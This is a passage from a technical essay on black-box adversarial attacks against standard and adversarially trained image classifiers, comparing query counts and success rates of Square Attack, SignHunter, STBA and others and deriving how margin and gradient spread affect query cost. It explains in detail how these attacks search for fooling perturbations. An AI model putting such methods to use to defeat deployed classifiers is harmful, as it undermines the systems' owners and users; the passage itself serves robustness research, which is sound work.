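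A region's dimension and the spread of gradients are separate quantities. A two-class linear classifier has one gradient direction for all inputs, yet the region it assigns to a class is half of pixel space and extends along every dimension. A fall in the participation ratio of the samples is therefore not evidence that robust models' gradients are more dispersed. It could even be evidence that they are less dispersed, if the long paths from different noise images run along the same few directions.

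The existing samples could test that possibility. Subtracting each starting noise image from its final sample would leave only the change gradient ascent made. If each change were then scaled to length one, the participation ratio would show whether a network's gradients move different starting images in similar directions, without counting the noise or the size of the change. This would be much closer to a measurement of gradient spread, although it would apply only to noise images and not to photographs.

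## How many more queries do attacks on robust models need?

The changes in a robust model's gradients could make an attacker's search easier or harder, so only measured attacks can show the net effect. Published averages suggest that an attacker needs roughly 5 to 20 times as many queries against a robust model as against a standard one. But those averages leave out failed attacks, and against most robust models more than half of all attacks fail, so the size of the effect depends heavily on how one counts failures.

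### How two common attacks search

Most of the figures come from two score-based attacks, Square Attack and SignHunter. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly introduced SignHunter in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019).

Square Attack is a random search. With an ℓ∞ budget, it starts by adding vertical stripes one pixel wide that raise or lower every colour channel by ε at random. At each step it picks a square at a random position, sets the perturbation inside it to +ε or −ε, with one random sign per colour channel, and queries the model. It keeps the new square only if the score gap has shrunk. The squares get smaller on a fixed schedule.

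The shape of the patches strongly affects the number of queries. On a standard ResNet-50 with ε = 0.05, Andriushchenko and colleagues needed 401 queries on average when each step changed scattered pixels with independent signs. Squares with independent signs took 153, and squares with one sign per channel took 73. They argue that squares work better because a convolutional network slides small filters over the image, and a square covers more complete filter positions than any other shape of the same area.

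SignHunter estimates only the signs of the gradient's entries, because that is all a step with an ℓ∞ budget uses. It starts with a guess, such as a plus sign for every pixel value, adds ε times the guess to the image and queries the model. It then flips all the signs, then each half in turn, then each quarter, and so on down to single pixel values. Each flip takes one query, and the attack keeps the flip if the loss does not fall. A full pass on CIFAR-10 takes up to 8,192 queries. If the loss is close to linear, the attack has every sign right by the end of the pass and is at least as strong as the fast gradient sign method. Attacks on standard models usually succeed long before the pass ends, because every query also tests a perturbation of the full size ε as a possible adversarial example.

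### Query counts on standard and robust networks

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly ran SignHunter on standard networks and on the adversarially trained networks that Mądry's group had set as public challenges:

| Network | ε (ℓ∞) | Query cap | Result | Average queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 0.3 | 10,000 | Fooled on every image | 11 |
| MNIST, robust | 0.3 | 5,000 | 91.5% accuracy left | 233 |
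| CIFAR-10, standard | 12/255 | 10,000 | Fooled on 93% of images | 121 |
| CIFAR-10, robust | 8/255 | 5,000 | 47.2% accuracy left | 569 |

A successful attack took 21 times as many queries on the robust MNIST network as on the standard one. On CIFAR-10 the ratio was 4.7, but the attack on the robust network had a smaller perturbation budget, which would have raised the count on any network. When Andriushchenko and colleagues cut the budget ε from 0.05 to 4/255, a little under a third of its original value, Square Attack's average on the same standard ResNet-50 rose from 73 queries to 652, and it began to fail on 0.3% of images. On Inception v3, the average rose from 197 to 1,013 and failures from 0.3% to 5.4%. The choice of ε can therefore change a query count by a larger factor than the 4.7 between the two CIFAR-10 networks.

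SignHunter was nearly as effective against the robust CIFAR-10 network as the strongest white-box attack at the time. It reduced the network's accuracy to 47.2%, compared with 44.7% for the white-box attack. If the network's clean accuracy was close to the 87.3% that Mądry and colleagues reported, SignHunter fooled it on about 94% as many images as the white-box attack did. Most of the images SignHunter failed on were probably ones for which nobody had found an adversarial example.

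Some adversarially trained networks can still be attacked with few queries. SignHunter also attacked an Inception v3 trained with Tramèr and colleagues' ensemble adversarial training. With ε = 0.0625, or about 16/255, the network's error rate rose from 26.7% on clean images to 40.6% after 20 queries and 90.8% after 1,000. The defence gave little protection against attackers who query the network, although it worked against perturbations transferred from other networks, which raised the error rate to at most 33.4%.

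### Raising the cap from 1,000 to 10,000 queries

If robust models only slowed attackers down, a higher cap would eventually close the gap. Liu, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *STBA*, ran several attacks at two caps on four standard and four robust CIFAR-10 networks. They gave Square Attack an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, and compared it with STBA, an attack of their own. The table shows the lowest and highest success rates in each group of four networks:

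| Attack and query cap | Standard networks | Robust networks |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, 1,000 | 90.3–99.6% | 13.3–23.1% |
| Square Attack, 10,000 | 99.7–99.9% | 20.7–34.1% |
| STBA, 1,000 | 99.6–100% | 61.5–80.1% |
| STBA, 10,000 | 100% | 93.3–98.2% |

With ten times as many queries, Square Attack's success rate on the robust networks rose by only 7 to 11 percentage points, and the attack still failed on about two thirds of the images or more.

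These success rates look too low, though. SignHunter fooled an older robust CIFAR-10 network on nearly half of the images it had classified correctly, with half the queries and a smaller ε. The newer networks are more robust, but the larger ε should have offset at least some of that. The same tables also contain entries that are hard to believe. One attack's success rate on a standard CIFAR-10 network falls from 84% to 58% when its query cap rises tenfold, and in the ImageNet results different attacks have identical success rates on all four robust networks. The pattern in the Square Attack figures is probably right, but the exact numbers are less reliable.

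STBA did much better because it does not keep to the ℓ∞ budget. It separates the fine detail of an image from the rest, shifts the pixels of the fine detail by small distances, and adds the two parts back together. To choose the shifts, it tries batches of random ones and estimates from the scores which way to adjust them. Moving a sharp edge slightly can change a pixel value by far more than 0.05, so many of these adversarial examples may lie outside the region covered by the robust networks' training. STBA also allows larger shifts as it uses up its queries, so a success after 8,000 queries may be due more to the larger shifts than to the longer search. Even so, robust networks slowed it down. With 1,000 queries, it fooled the standard networks on almost every image and the robust ones on 62% to 80%.

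### Thirteen attacks on one pair of networks

The cleanest comparison on large images is in *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024). Djilani and colleagues noticed that the designers of black-box attacks had mostly tested them on undefended networks, often with large perturbation budgets. In their first experiment, they ran 13 attacks on two ResNet-50s, one standard and one adversarially trained, with 5,000 ImageNet validation images and an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. They measured success rates but did not count queries.

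Nine of the attacks compute a perturbation on a surrogate and then try it on the target without any search. The other four query the target. Square Attack and SignFlip, a label-only attack, rely entirely on the target's answers and had a cap of 1,000 queries each. BASES and TREMBA combine queries with surrogates. BASES computes perturbations on ten surrogates at once and uses the target's answers to decide how much weight each surrogate gets. TREMBA first trains a generator of perturbations on four surrogates, then searches over the generator's inputs. These are the success rates for the three strongest query-based attacks, with AutoAttack for comparison:

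| Attack | Standard ResNet-50 | Robust ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| TREMBA | 89.56% | 3.56% |
| BASES | 81.08% | 2.83% |
| Square Attack | 79.04% | 16.06% |
| AutoAttack | – | 43.84% |

Square Attack was the weakest of the three on the standard network and by far the strongest on the robust one. SignFlip fooled the robust network on 4.3% of images, and none of the nine attacks without queries reached 3%. All the surrogates in this experiment were standard networks. This partly explains why BASES and TREMBA did so much worse on the robust network, since Djilani and colleagues later got better results on robust targets with robust surrogates.

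The low cap of 1,000 queries may have lowered Square Attack's success rate by about 20 points even on the standard network. With a cap of 10,000 at the same ε, Andriushchenko and colleagues fooled a standard ResNet-50 on 99.7% of images. To check whether the attacks on the robust network had run out of queries, Djilani and colleagues gave BASES and TREMBA more computation. At 4/255, they quadrupled TREMBA's search from about 4,000 queries per image to about 16,000, and its success rate rose from 3.56% to 5.24%. They also quadrupled the steps that BASES takes on its surrogates, which did not help, but those steps do not query the target.

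A further test, with ε raised to 16/255, doubled the query budget of both attacks. On the robust network, BASES's success rate rose from 13.76% to 14.05% and TREMBA's from 32.67% to 37.79%. Djilani and colleagues call the effect negligible. That is a fair description for BASES, which can only adjust ten weights and may soon run out of useful changes. TREMBA's gain of five points is modest but real, and neither result is much evidence about attacks that don't depend on surrogates. For Square Attack, they doubled the query budget only in a test that also raised ε to 16/255. Its success rate on the robust network then apparently reached 79%, but the extra queries and the fourfold larger perturbation could each have contributed, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

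### Square Attack and AutoAttack on better defences

The second experiment used nine robust networks from RobustBench, again at 4/255. Djilani and colleagues list Square Attack's success rate for seven of them. The last column divides it by AutoAttack's:

| Robust network | AutoAttack | Square Attack, 1,000 queries | Square Attack as a share of AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.5% | 20.6% | 41% |
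| ResNet-50 | 43.8% | 16.1% | 37% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 42.9% | 15.1% | 35% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 28.0% | 8.9% | 32% |
| Swin-B | 27.1% | 8.7% | 32% |
| Swin-L | 26.0% | 8.7% | 33% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 26.0% | 8.6% | 33% |

The first three networks had plain adversarial training. The other four are newer architectures whose training added heavy data augmentation, pretraining on more data and weight averaging. Between ResNet-18 and Swin-L, Square Attack's success rate fell by more than half, and AutoAttack's fell by almost half. On every network, Square Attack succeeded on between a third and two fifths as many images as AutoAttack did. The better defences mainly reduced the number of images that can be attacked at all, and only slightly reduced the share of those images that Square Attack could successfully attack within 1,000 queries.

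Among the four newest networks, size made little difference. Square Attack did equally well on Swin-B and Swin-L, though Swin-L has more than twice as many parameters.

AutoAttack had a success rate of 34.8% against one of the remaining two networks, a small vision transformer with convolutional first layers. The other combines a robust network with a standard one to keep more accuracy on clean images. AutoAttack fooled it on 25.5% of images, the lowest rate in the set, but BASES fooled it on 4.8%, compared with 1.3% for Swin-L. Networks that ranked well under AutoAttack usually resisted black-box attacks well too, but this one was an exception. Djilani and colleagues suspect that attacks computed on standard surrogates work on its standard half.

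### What counts as "more queries"

Reports that attacks on a robust model need "more queries" combine three outcomes. Some images have no adversarial example within the perturbation budget, so no number of queries would be enough. Others have one, but the attack doesn't find it before reaching its query limit. On the rest, the attack succeeds but needs more queries than it would on a standard model.

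In practice, nobody can be sure that an image has no adversarial example. The usual evidence is that the strongest available attack found none, but even strong attacks can miss many. When Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked a robust MNIST network with an ℓ2 budget of 2.5, PGD with 100 random restarts left it with 36.0% accuracy. A single run of Square Attack, which does not use gradients, left it with 2.4%. Relying on PGD alone would have wrongly counted about a third of the images as having no adversarial example.

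Whether a black-box attack misses an adversarial example or finds it late depends only on the query limit. On the same MNIST network, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, SignHunter reduced accuracy to 91.5% with 5,000 queries. Square Attack reduced it to 88.25% with 50 runs of up to 20,000 queries each, a total of up to a million queries per image. The best white-box result was 88.13%. With enough queries, the black-box attack succeeded on almost every image where a white-box attack could.

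An invented example shows how much the counting matters. Suppose that an attack with a cap of 10,000 queries runs on 100 images. Against a standard model it succeeds on 95 of them, after 200 queries on average. Against a robust model, only 40 of the images have an adversarial example within the budget, and the attack succeeds on 16 of those, after 900 queries on average. The comparison then depends on which images go into the average:

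| Images in the average | Standard model | Robust model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes only | 200 | 900 | 4.5 |
| All images, with each failure counted as 10,000 | 690 | 8,544 | 12.4 |
| The same, but only the 40 attackable images for the robust model | 690 | 6,360 | 9.2 |

The standard model's average of 690 queries is (95 × 200 + 5 × 10,000) / 100, and the robust model's average of 8,544 is (16 × 900 + 84 × 10,000) / 100. Without the 60 images that have no adversarial example, the robust model's average is (16 × 900 + 24 × 10,000) / 40, or 6,360.

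The ratio of 4.5 ignores 84 of the robust model's 100 images. The ratio of 12.4 includes them, but it partly measures the cap. If the attacker raised the cap to 100,000 and gained no new successes on either model, the ratio would rise to 16.2, even though neither model had become harder to fool. With ever higher caps, it would approach 16.8, which is the 84 failures on the robust model divided by the 5 on the other. The ratio of 9.2 comes closer to measuring how many more queries the search itself needs, because it leaves out images on which no search could succeed. But it still counts 10,000 queries for each of the 24 missed images, which would need more, and it compares 40 images on the robust model with 100 on the other.

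When Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly added up the queries used by different attacks, they counted each failure as using the maximum number allowed. The same formula gives about 4,600 queries per image for their robust MNIST network and 11 for their standard one. The ratio becomes more than 400 instead of 21, and almost all of the difference comes from failed attacks, which each used 5,000 queries.

Averaging only over successes has the opposite fault, because it leaves out the hard images. Andriushchenko and colleagues found this when comparing attacks on a standard Inception v3 with an ℓ2 budget of 5. Square Attack averaged 1,100 queries per success and another attack, SimBA, averaged 651, but SimBA failed on 35.5% of the images and Square Attack on only 7.1%. On the images where every attack in the comparison succeeded, Square Attack averaged 352 queries and SimBA 647.

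The same bias affects comparisons between models. A robust model's average covers only the images on which it is weakest, while a standard model's average covers nearly all images. In the invented example, if the attack needed only 50 queries against the standard model on the 16 images where it also fooled the robust one, the ratio on those images would be 18, four times the ratio of the published averages. The bias can also distort comparisons between perturbation budgets. In single runs on the robust MNIST network, Square Attack did better with an ℓ2 budget of 2, which left 16.0% accuracy, than with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, which left 87.0%. The averages alone would suggest the opposite, because the attack used 1,454 queries per success with the ℓ2 budget and 299 with the ℓ∞ budget.

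### A lower bound from medians

A median avoids much of this trouble because it doesn't require assigning a made-up query count to failed attacks. If more than half of the attacks fail, the median must be above the cap.

Two of the experiments can be compared because both used a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. On the standard network, Andriushchenko and colleagues reported a median of 213 queries, and the attack failed too rarely to distort that figure much. On the robust network, Djilani and colleagues fooled 16.06% of images within 1,000 queries, while AutoAttack showed that at least 43.84% could be fooled. Square Attack therefore needed more than 1,000 queries on well over half of the images that could be fooled, so the median for those images was at least 4.7 times the standard network's 213.

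This bound is rough because the two papers used different samples of images, and their first squares covered about 5% of the image in one and 80% in the other, which may have changed the speed of the attack. The results also give no upper bound, since a median above 1,000 could be 1,500 or 50,000. Running Square Attack with a much higher query cap, only on images where AutoAttack succeeds, would show how large the increase is if the share of successes were plotted against the number of queries. This experiment would not explain the increase, because an image can be attackable on both networks and still lie much further from the robust network's decision boundary.

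## How do margin and gradient spread each change the query count?

A short calculation illustrates how many more queries an attacker can need when the decision boundary is farther away. In this example, the classifier's scores are linear within reach of the attack, and the attacker has an ℓ2 budget and sees exact scores. The attacker measures the gradient along some directions and then takes a single step. The margins are invented and real attacks are messier, but each part of the calculation rests on a published result.

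### Margin alone

Write $\rho$ for the margin, which is the score gap $m$ divided by the length of the gradient $w$. A step of length ε along a direction $v$ closes $\varepsilon \|w\|_2\, c$ of the gap, where $c$ is the cosine between $v$ and $w$. The step therefore fools the classifier if

$$c \ge \frac{\rho}{\varepsilon}.$$

If the margin is a fifth of the budget, even a poor estimate of the gradient will do, because its cosine with the true gradient only needs to be 0.2. The required cosine rises to 0.8 when the margin is four fifths of the budget.

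The other half of the calculation is how good an estimate a given number of queries buys. Suppose the attacker measures the slope along $q$ random perpendicular directions, with one query for each and one for the unchanged image. Cheng, Wu and Zhu (2021), in *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms*, prove that the best use of the answers is to multiply each direction by its slope and add up the results. The expected squared cosine between this estimate and the gradient is exactly $q/d$. The reason is that the gradient's squared cosines with a full set of $d$ perpendicular directions add up to one, and random directions get equal shares on average. Setting $q/d$ equal to the square of the required cosine gives

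$$q \approx d\left(\frac{\rho}{\varepsilon}\right)^2 .$$

On CIFAR-10, $d$ is 3,072 and a common ℓ2 budget is 0.5. The attacker needs about 123 directions when the margin is 0.1 and about 1,966 when it is 0.4. Quadrupling the margin thus multiplies the number of queries by 16, even though the gradient directions have not changed. As the margin approaches the budget, the attacker needs the whole gradient, and if the margin exceeds the budget, no number of queries helps.

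These counts are averages. With 123 directions, the squared cosine typically varies by about 12% from one random choice to the next, so an attacker who wants to be nearly certain of success needs a few dozen more directions. Spreading the measurements over several steps doesn't change the counts as long as the classifier is linear and the directions are new each time.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, derived the same law geometrically. They proved that, for a linear classifier, the shortest perturbation that changes the predicted class within a random $q$-dimensional subspace is about $\sqrt{d/q}$ times the distance to the boundary. Requiring this length to be at most ε gives the same formula. They also tested the law on four standard networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with 1,000 images each. In subspaces with a quarter of the dimensions,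 the average length was within 1% of the prediction. With a hundredth of the dimensions, it was 4% to 10% longer than predicted, which would raise the query count by at most about a fifth.

In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023), Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues ran PGD inside random subspaces on standard networks for the same three datasets. For ℓ2 budgets, the curves of success rate against ε nearly coincided once the researchers multiplied ε by the square root of the subspace's share of the input dimensions. Both experiments used the networks' gradients to search the subspace, so they confirm the geometry but don't measure query counts. Neither included an adversarially trained network.

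### A subspace known in advance

Random directions are the best choice only for an attacker who knows nothing about the gradient. Ilyas and colleagues proved a similar optimality result for least-squares estimates, and argued that further savings have to come from prior knowledge. A shared subspace is knowledge of this kind. Suppose that $k$ directions hold a share $s$ of the gradient's squared length, a quantity that also appears, under the name $A^2$, in the analysis of *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (2019). If the attacker picks $q$ random directions inside that subspace, the expected squared cosine is $sq/k$, and the query count becomes

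$$q \approx \frac{k}{s}\left(\frac{\rho}{\varepsilon}\right)^2, \qquad \text{provided that } s \ge \left(\frac{\rho}{\varepsilon}\right)^2 .$$

The condition is needed because the attacker can probe at most $k$ independent directions in the subspace, and probing all $k$ gives a cosine of only $\sqrt{s}$.

Margin and spread multiply each other in this formula. With the same $d$ and ε as before, the counts are:

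| Margin | No known subspace | $k$ = 300, $s$ = 0.8 | $k$ = 600, $s$ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 123 | 15 | 34 |
| 0.4 | 1,966 | 240 | 549 |

Moving from the top to the bottom of any column increases the margin and multiplies the query count by 16. Moving from the 300-dimensional subspace to the wider, less complete one multiplies the count by 2.3, and removing the subspace multiplies it by 8.2. A model that went from the top of the middle column to the bottom of the last would need about 37 times as many queries, mostly because of the margin. These numbers are invented, and others would give different proportions. But the count grows with the square of the margin, so a modest change in margin can match a drastic change in spread. In this example, losing the whole 300-dimensional subspace increases the count as much as making the margin 2.9 times as large.

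Because of the condition on $s$, a subspace can work on one model and fail on another even when the two models' gradients point in exactly the same directions. If a subspace holds half of the squared gradient, its best direction has a cosine of 0.71 with the gradient. This is enough when the margin is 0.1, because the attacker needs only 0.2. When the margin is 0.4, the attacker needs 0.8, and the subspace fails however many queries the attacker makes in it. Someone who tried the subspace on both models might well conclude, wrongly, that the model with the larger margin had lost its shared directions.

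A single good guess loses its value in the same way. Cheng and colleagues also work out the case where the attacker starts with one direction whose squared cosine with the gradient is $D$, perhaps from a surrogate model. Adding $q$ random directions gives an expected squared cosine of

$$D + \frac{q}{d-1}\,(1-D).$$

If the guess has a cosine of 0.3, it is enough by itself at a margin of 0.1, so the attacker needs none of the 123 random directions required without it. At a margin of 0.4, the attacker still needs about 1,856 random directions instead of 1,966, a reduction of less than 6%.

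### Counting perpendicular directions

The earlier point that the number of perpendicular adversarial directions at an image depends on the margin has an exact form. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, prove that the largest number of perpendicular directions that all have a cosine of at least $\alpha$ with the gradient is

$$\min\left(\left\lfloor \frac{1}{\alpha^2} \right\rfloor,\, d\right).$$

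The number of perpendicular directions can't be larger, because their squared cosines with the gradient add up to at most one and each is at least $\alpha^2$. This maximum can be reached because a set of perpendicular directions can always be rotated until the gradient makes the same angle with all of them.

With $\alpha = \rho/\varepsilon$, the count is 25 for a margin of 0.1 and 1 for a margin of 0.4. So adversarial directions that seem to fill a 25-dimensional space can shrink to a single line when the margin grows, even if the gradient doesn't change.

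The same paper used the construction to search for adversarial directions on a small fully connected MNIST network. With an ℓ2 budget of 5, it found an average of 44 perpendicular adversarial perturbations per image, and more than 200 for the most vulnerable images. If the lemma held exactly and every margin quadrupled, the average would drop below three. Tramèr and colleagues left the corresponding result for ℓ∞ budgets as an open problem.

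### The fooling rate of a subspace

The analysis so far has assumed that every image has the same margin and the same share of its gradient in the subspace. Dohmatob and colleagues drop both assumptions. They call a subspace $V$ adversarially $(\alpha, \delta)$-viable if, for at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of inputs, the part of the scaled gradient inside $V$ has length $\alpha$ or more. That length is the largest cosine between the gradient and any direction in $V$.

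For a random $k$-dimensional subspace and any $t$ between zero and $\sqrt{k/d}$, this cosine is at least $\sqrt{k/d} - t$ with probability at least $1 - 2e^{-t^2 d/2}$. For 123 random directions on CIFAR-10, the cosine is therefore at least 0.15 with a probability of at least about 96%.

They prove that the subspace of the top $k$ eigenvectors is viable with $\delta = (1-s_k)/(1-\alpha^2)$, which is the guarantee for individual images described earlier. The squared length inside the subspace averages $s_k$ over the inputs and never exceeds one. If a fraction $p$ of inputs have length at least $\alpha$ inside the subspace, the average is at most $p + (1-p)\alpha^2$, and solving for $p$ gives $p \ge 1-\delta$.

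The guarantee depends on the required cosine, $\rho/\varepsilon$, so it weakens as the margin grows. For a subspace with $s_k$ = 0.8, the theorem guarantees that at least 79% of images have enough of their gradient inside the subspace at a margin of 0.1, but only 44% at a margin of 0.4. With $s_k$ = 0.5, it guarantees 48% at the smaller margin and nothing at the larger one. Attacks could still succeed without the guarantee, since an average of one half could come from half the images having gradients entirely inside the subspace and half entirely outside. An attacker would then succeed on half of the images at either margin.

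Their main result turns viability into a fooling rate, which is the share of inputs that some perturbation in $V$ of length ε or less can push across the boundary. For a two-class linear classifier, an input counts as fooled exactly when its margin is at most ε times its cosine with $V$. Curved classifiers need two more quantities. Let $L$ limit how fast the gradient changes, so that moving a distance $r$ changes it by at most $Lr$, and suppose that the gradient is at least $\beta$ long on all but a fraction $\gamma$ of inputs. Then, for budgets up to $\alpha\beta/L$,

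$$\mathbb{E}_V\big[\mathrm{FR}(V;\varepsilon)\big] \;\ge\; \Pr\!\Big(\rho(X) \le \frac{\alpha\varepsilon}{2}\Big) - \delta - \gamma .$$

The probability on the right depends on the distribution of margins, while $\alpha$ and $\delta$ describe the alignment between the subspace and the gradients. The factor of one half allows for curvature, because the loss may flatten out as the attacker moves. It doubles the required cosine and quadruples the number of random directions, from 123 to 492 at a margin of 0.1. At a margin of 0.4 the required cosine would be 1.6, above the maximum of 1, so the bound gives no guarantee, even though the model may still be easy to attack. If the gradient hardly changes within the budget, a second version of the theorem replaces the one half with a small correction.

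Dohmatob and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the fooling rate for classifiers whose score is a convex function of the input. If no input has a cosine above $\tilde\alpha$ with the subspace, the rate is at most the share of inputs with a margin of $\tilde\alpha\varepsilon$ or less.

Both bounds depend on the margin divided by the cosine. Doubling every margin has the same effect as halving every cosine, so larger margins cannot be distinguished from lost alignment using the fooling rate of a fixed subspace at a fixed budget. The MNIST test by Gupta and colleagues has this weakness.

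Running the attack at many budgets, with and without the restriction to the subspace, avoids the problem. Suppose an unrestricted attack on a network fools half of the images at a budget of 0.4, and an attack confined to the subspace needs a budget of 0.57 to do the same. If the network is close to linear and the cosine is similar for all images, the cosine must be about 0.4/0.57, or 0.7. The margins cancel out of this ratio, so one could compare it between a standard and a robust network.

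### What every attacker has to pay

The query formula describes one way of attacking, and another might need fewer queries. Only a lower bound that covers all attacks can rule that out. Głuch and Urbanke (2020) seek such a bound in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*. Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the data distribution, the true labels and the training algorithm, but not the training set. The attacker queries the predicted label at chosen points, then must produce a rule for perturbing every possible input without further queries. The query complexity is the smallest number of queries that lets some attacker cause, with 99% probability, at least half as many errors as a white-box attacker could.

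Because the definition measures success against the white-box attacker, images with no adversarial example within the budget don't count as failures. It also counts queries over the whole set of images. If a linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere, the attacker can estimate it once and then attack any number of images. The formula above instead counts queries for each image separately and assumes the shared subspace is already known. In practice someone has to find the subspace first, and the effort per image is negligible only if the subspace is used for many images.

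Their general bound comes from counting. With $q$ yes-or-no answers, an attacker can tell apart at most $2^q$ cases, and has one perturbation rule for each. Suppose that no single rule works on more than a fraction $p$ of the classifiers that training might have produced. Then the attacker needs at least

$$q \ge \log_2 \frac{1-\kappa}{p}$$

queries, where $\kappa$ is the permitted probability of failure. If the best rule works on one classifier in a million, that comes to 20 queries. Głuch and Urbanke describe $p$ as a measure of the entropy of the decision boundary, meaning how unpredictable it is to someone who has not seen the training data.

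The bound is stronger in two artificial problems. In the first, a classifier copies the label of the nearest training point, and the data lie along two parallel lines. The number of queries grows at least in proportion to the size of the training set, because each stretch of the boundary depends only on nearby training points and learning one stretch reveals little about the next. The second problem has two classes on concentric spheres and a network with a quadratic activation. The boundary is an ellipsoid with about $d^2$ parameters, and about that many queries are expected to be enough for an attacker. For a simplified version, in which the errors form a single randomly placed cap, the number of queries is provably proportional to $d$. Extending this result to the real network depends on a conjecture.

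A last theorem gives a lower bound on the query count that grows with accuracy. It applies when, at every point an attack can reach, the chance of training a network that errs there is no larger than the overall error rate. If the overall rate is one in a million and a white-box attacker can raise it to one half, any attacker needs at least 17 queries. This guaranteed minimum is far below the hundreds of queries that attacks on robust networks take.

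Głuch and Urbanke show that the query count also depends on the attacker's uncertainty about which network training produced, which neither the margin nor the spread of gradients across images captures. Their results don't show whether adversarial training increases this uncertainty. The results also assume that the attacker sees only labels. An exact score carries much more information than a one-bit label, and $d+1$ exact scores are enough to determine a two-class linear classifier on $d$-dimensional inputs completely.

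### Where the linear model fails

Curvature is the most obvious problem. Fawzi and colleagues extend their law to curved boundaries, but only if the curvature multiplied by the margin is below about $0.2\,q/d$. At a margin of 0.1, where $q/d$ is 0.04, the boundary's radius of curvature must be at least 125 times the margin. At a margin of 0.4 it must be only about 8 times as large as the margin, because the attacker uses many more directions. Robust networks also tend to be flatter, as the earlier curvature measurements showed. *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (2025), which estimates the boundary's curvature from queries alone, also reports a connection between curvature and robustness. The formula should therefore be more reliable for robust networks than for standard ones.

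When the linear formula fails, it can make an attack look either harder or easier than it is. Dohmatob and colleagues consider inputs spread evenly through a ball of radius one, where the classifier assigns one class inside the ball and another outside. In 3,072 dimensions, nearly all of the volume lies just under the surface. A step of length 0.1 along any fixed direction, chosen without any queries, takes at least 97% of the points out of the ball. The linear formula would predict a little under half, because a random direction points away from the nearest part of the boundary half of the time. But the surface curves towards the attacker, so a step either way along the line usually leaves the ball. If the points instead start outside the ball and the attacker has to move them inside, a search confined to a subspace can miss the ball entirely, however many queries the attacker makes.

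An ℓ∞ budget changes the exponent, at least for some attacks. When Godfrey and colleagues let PGD change only a random subset of the pixel values, success depended on ε times the subset's share of the pixel values, with no square root. An attacker who learns the gradient's signs one pixel value at a time therefore needs about $d$ times the ratio of margin to budget, both in the ℓ∞ norm. Ratios of 0.2 and 0.8 require 614 and 2,458 queries, so a margin four times as large requires only four times as many queries.

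The query count again grows with the square of the margin if the attacker measures slopes along random directions that cover the whole image and then steps along the signs of the estimate. If the gradient's entries are roughly normally distributed, this step achieves $\sqrt{q/d}$ of what a step along the true signs would, and the counts are again 123 and 1,966. SignHunter should behave similarly on a linear loss. It takes about $2B$ queries to choose the best sign for each of $B$ equal blocks of unrelated entries, and the result achieves about $\sqrt{B/d}$ of the maximum. When the attacker probes single pixel values, the query count depends less on the margin, mainly because this method is so inefficient when the margin is small.

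Random search, as in Square Attack, fits the formula least well because it never estimates a gradient. Cheng and colleagues expect methods that only compare values to need more queries than finite differences, because they discard the size of each change. Yet on a standard ImageNet ResNet-50, Square Attack took 73 queries on average, and 401 when it changed scattered pixels instead of squares. With 401 random measurements in 150,528 dimensions, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients would be only 0.05. The square law would then put the network's typical margin at around a twentieth of the budget. The difference between 401 and 73 would reflect how well squares match the structure of the network's gradients. This estimate is crude because the formula was not meant for such an attack.

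Label-only attacks fit the model more closely, since many of them estimate a direction. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) analyses them using the same expected squared cosine, for estimates that combine random directions with the gradients of surrogate models. A label gives the attacker less information than a score, so reaching the same cosine takes more queries, but the cosine needed for a straight step still depends on the ratio of margin to budget.

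## Do shared search directions still help against robust models?

Some black-box attacks search only along directions that the attacker chose in advance using the gradients of other images or models. If adversarial training destroys the structure behind those directions, these guided attacks should lose their advantage over unguided ones on robust models. Testing this requires comparing both kinds of attack on the same model, because larger margins make every attack less successful, and a drop in the guided attack's success rate alone does not show that it lost its advantage.

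Directions can be shared across images or across models. The hypothesis of shared directions is that one fixed set contains a large part of the gradient for most images. An attacker with a surrogate model relies instead on the surrogate and the target having similar gradients at the same image. They can be similar at every image even if no two images have similar gradients.

### Searching a smaller space

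The simplest way to use shared structure is to search over fewer numbers. In *AutoZOOM* (Tu, Ting and colleagues, 2018), the attacker adjusts a short vector $\delta'$, which a fixed decoder $D$ turns into a full-size perturbation $D(\delta')$. At each step, the attacker nudges $\delta'$ in a random direction, uses two queries to measure the change in the loss, and updates $\delta'$ accordingly. The decoder is either a function that smoothly enlarges a small image or the second half of an autoencoder trained on unlabelled images. $\delta'$ had 192 dimensions instead of 3,072 on CIFAR-10, and about 3,100 instead of 268,203 on ImageNet.

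AutoZOOM needed at least 93% fewer queries than ZOO, mostly because it estimated the gradient along random directions instead of one coordinate at a time. A smaller search space can't explain the difference, because ZOO searched an equally small space in that comparison. To isolate the effect of the smaller space, Tu and colleagues ran AutoZOOM with and without the autoencoder. The autoencoder cut the average number of queries by 35–40% on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it cut the number by at least 95%, and the attack without it did not succeed within 200,000 queries.

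The linear query formula can be used to estimate how much of the gradient these small spaces hold. Searching only a $k$-dimensional subspace that holds a share $s$ of the gradient's squared length multiplies the query count by $k/(sd)$. On CIFAR-10, $k/d$ is one sixteenth, so using 35–40% fewer queries implies that $s$ is about 0.1, compared with 0.06 for a random subspace of that size. On ImageNet, using 95% fewer queries implies that $s$ is at least 0.23, about 20 times the share of a random subspace. These estimates are crude, since the autoencoder's outputs don't form a linear subspace and the attack takes many steps. But they fit the earlier finding that standard networks' gradients have lower frequencies on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

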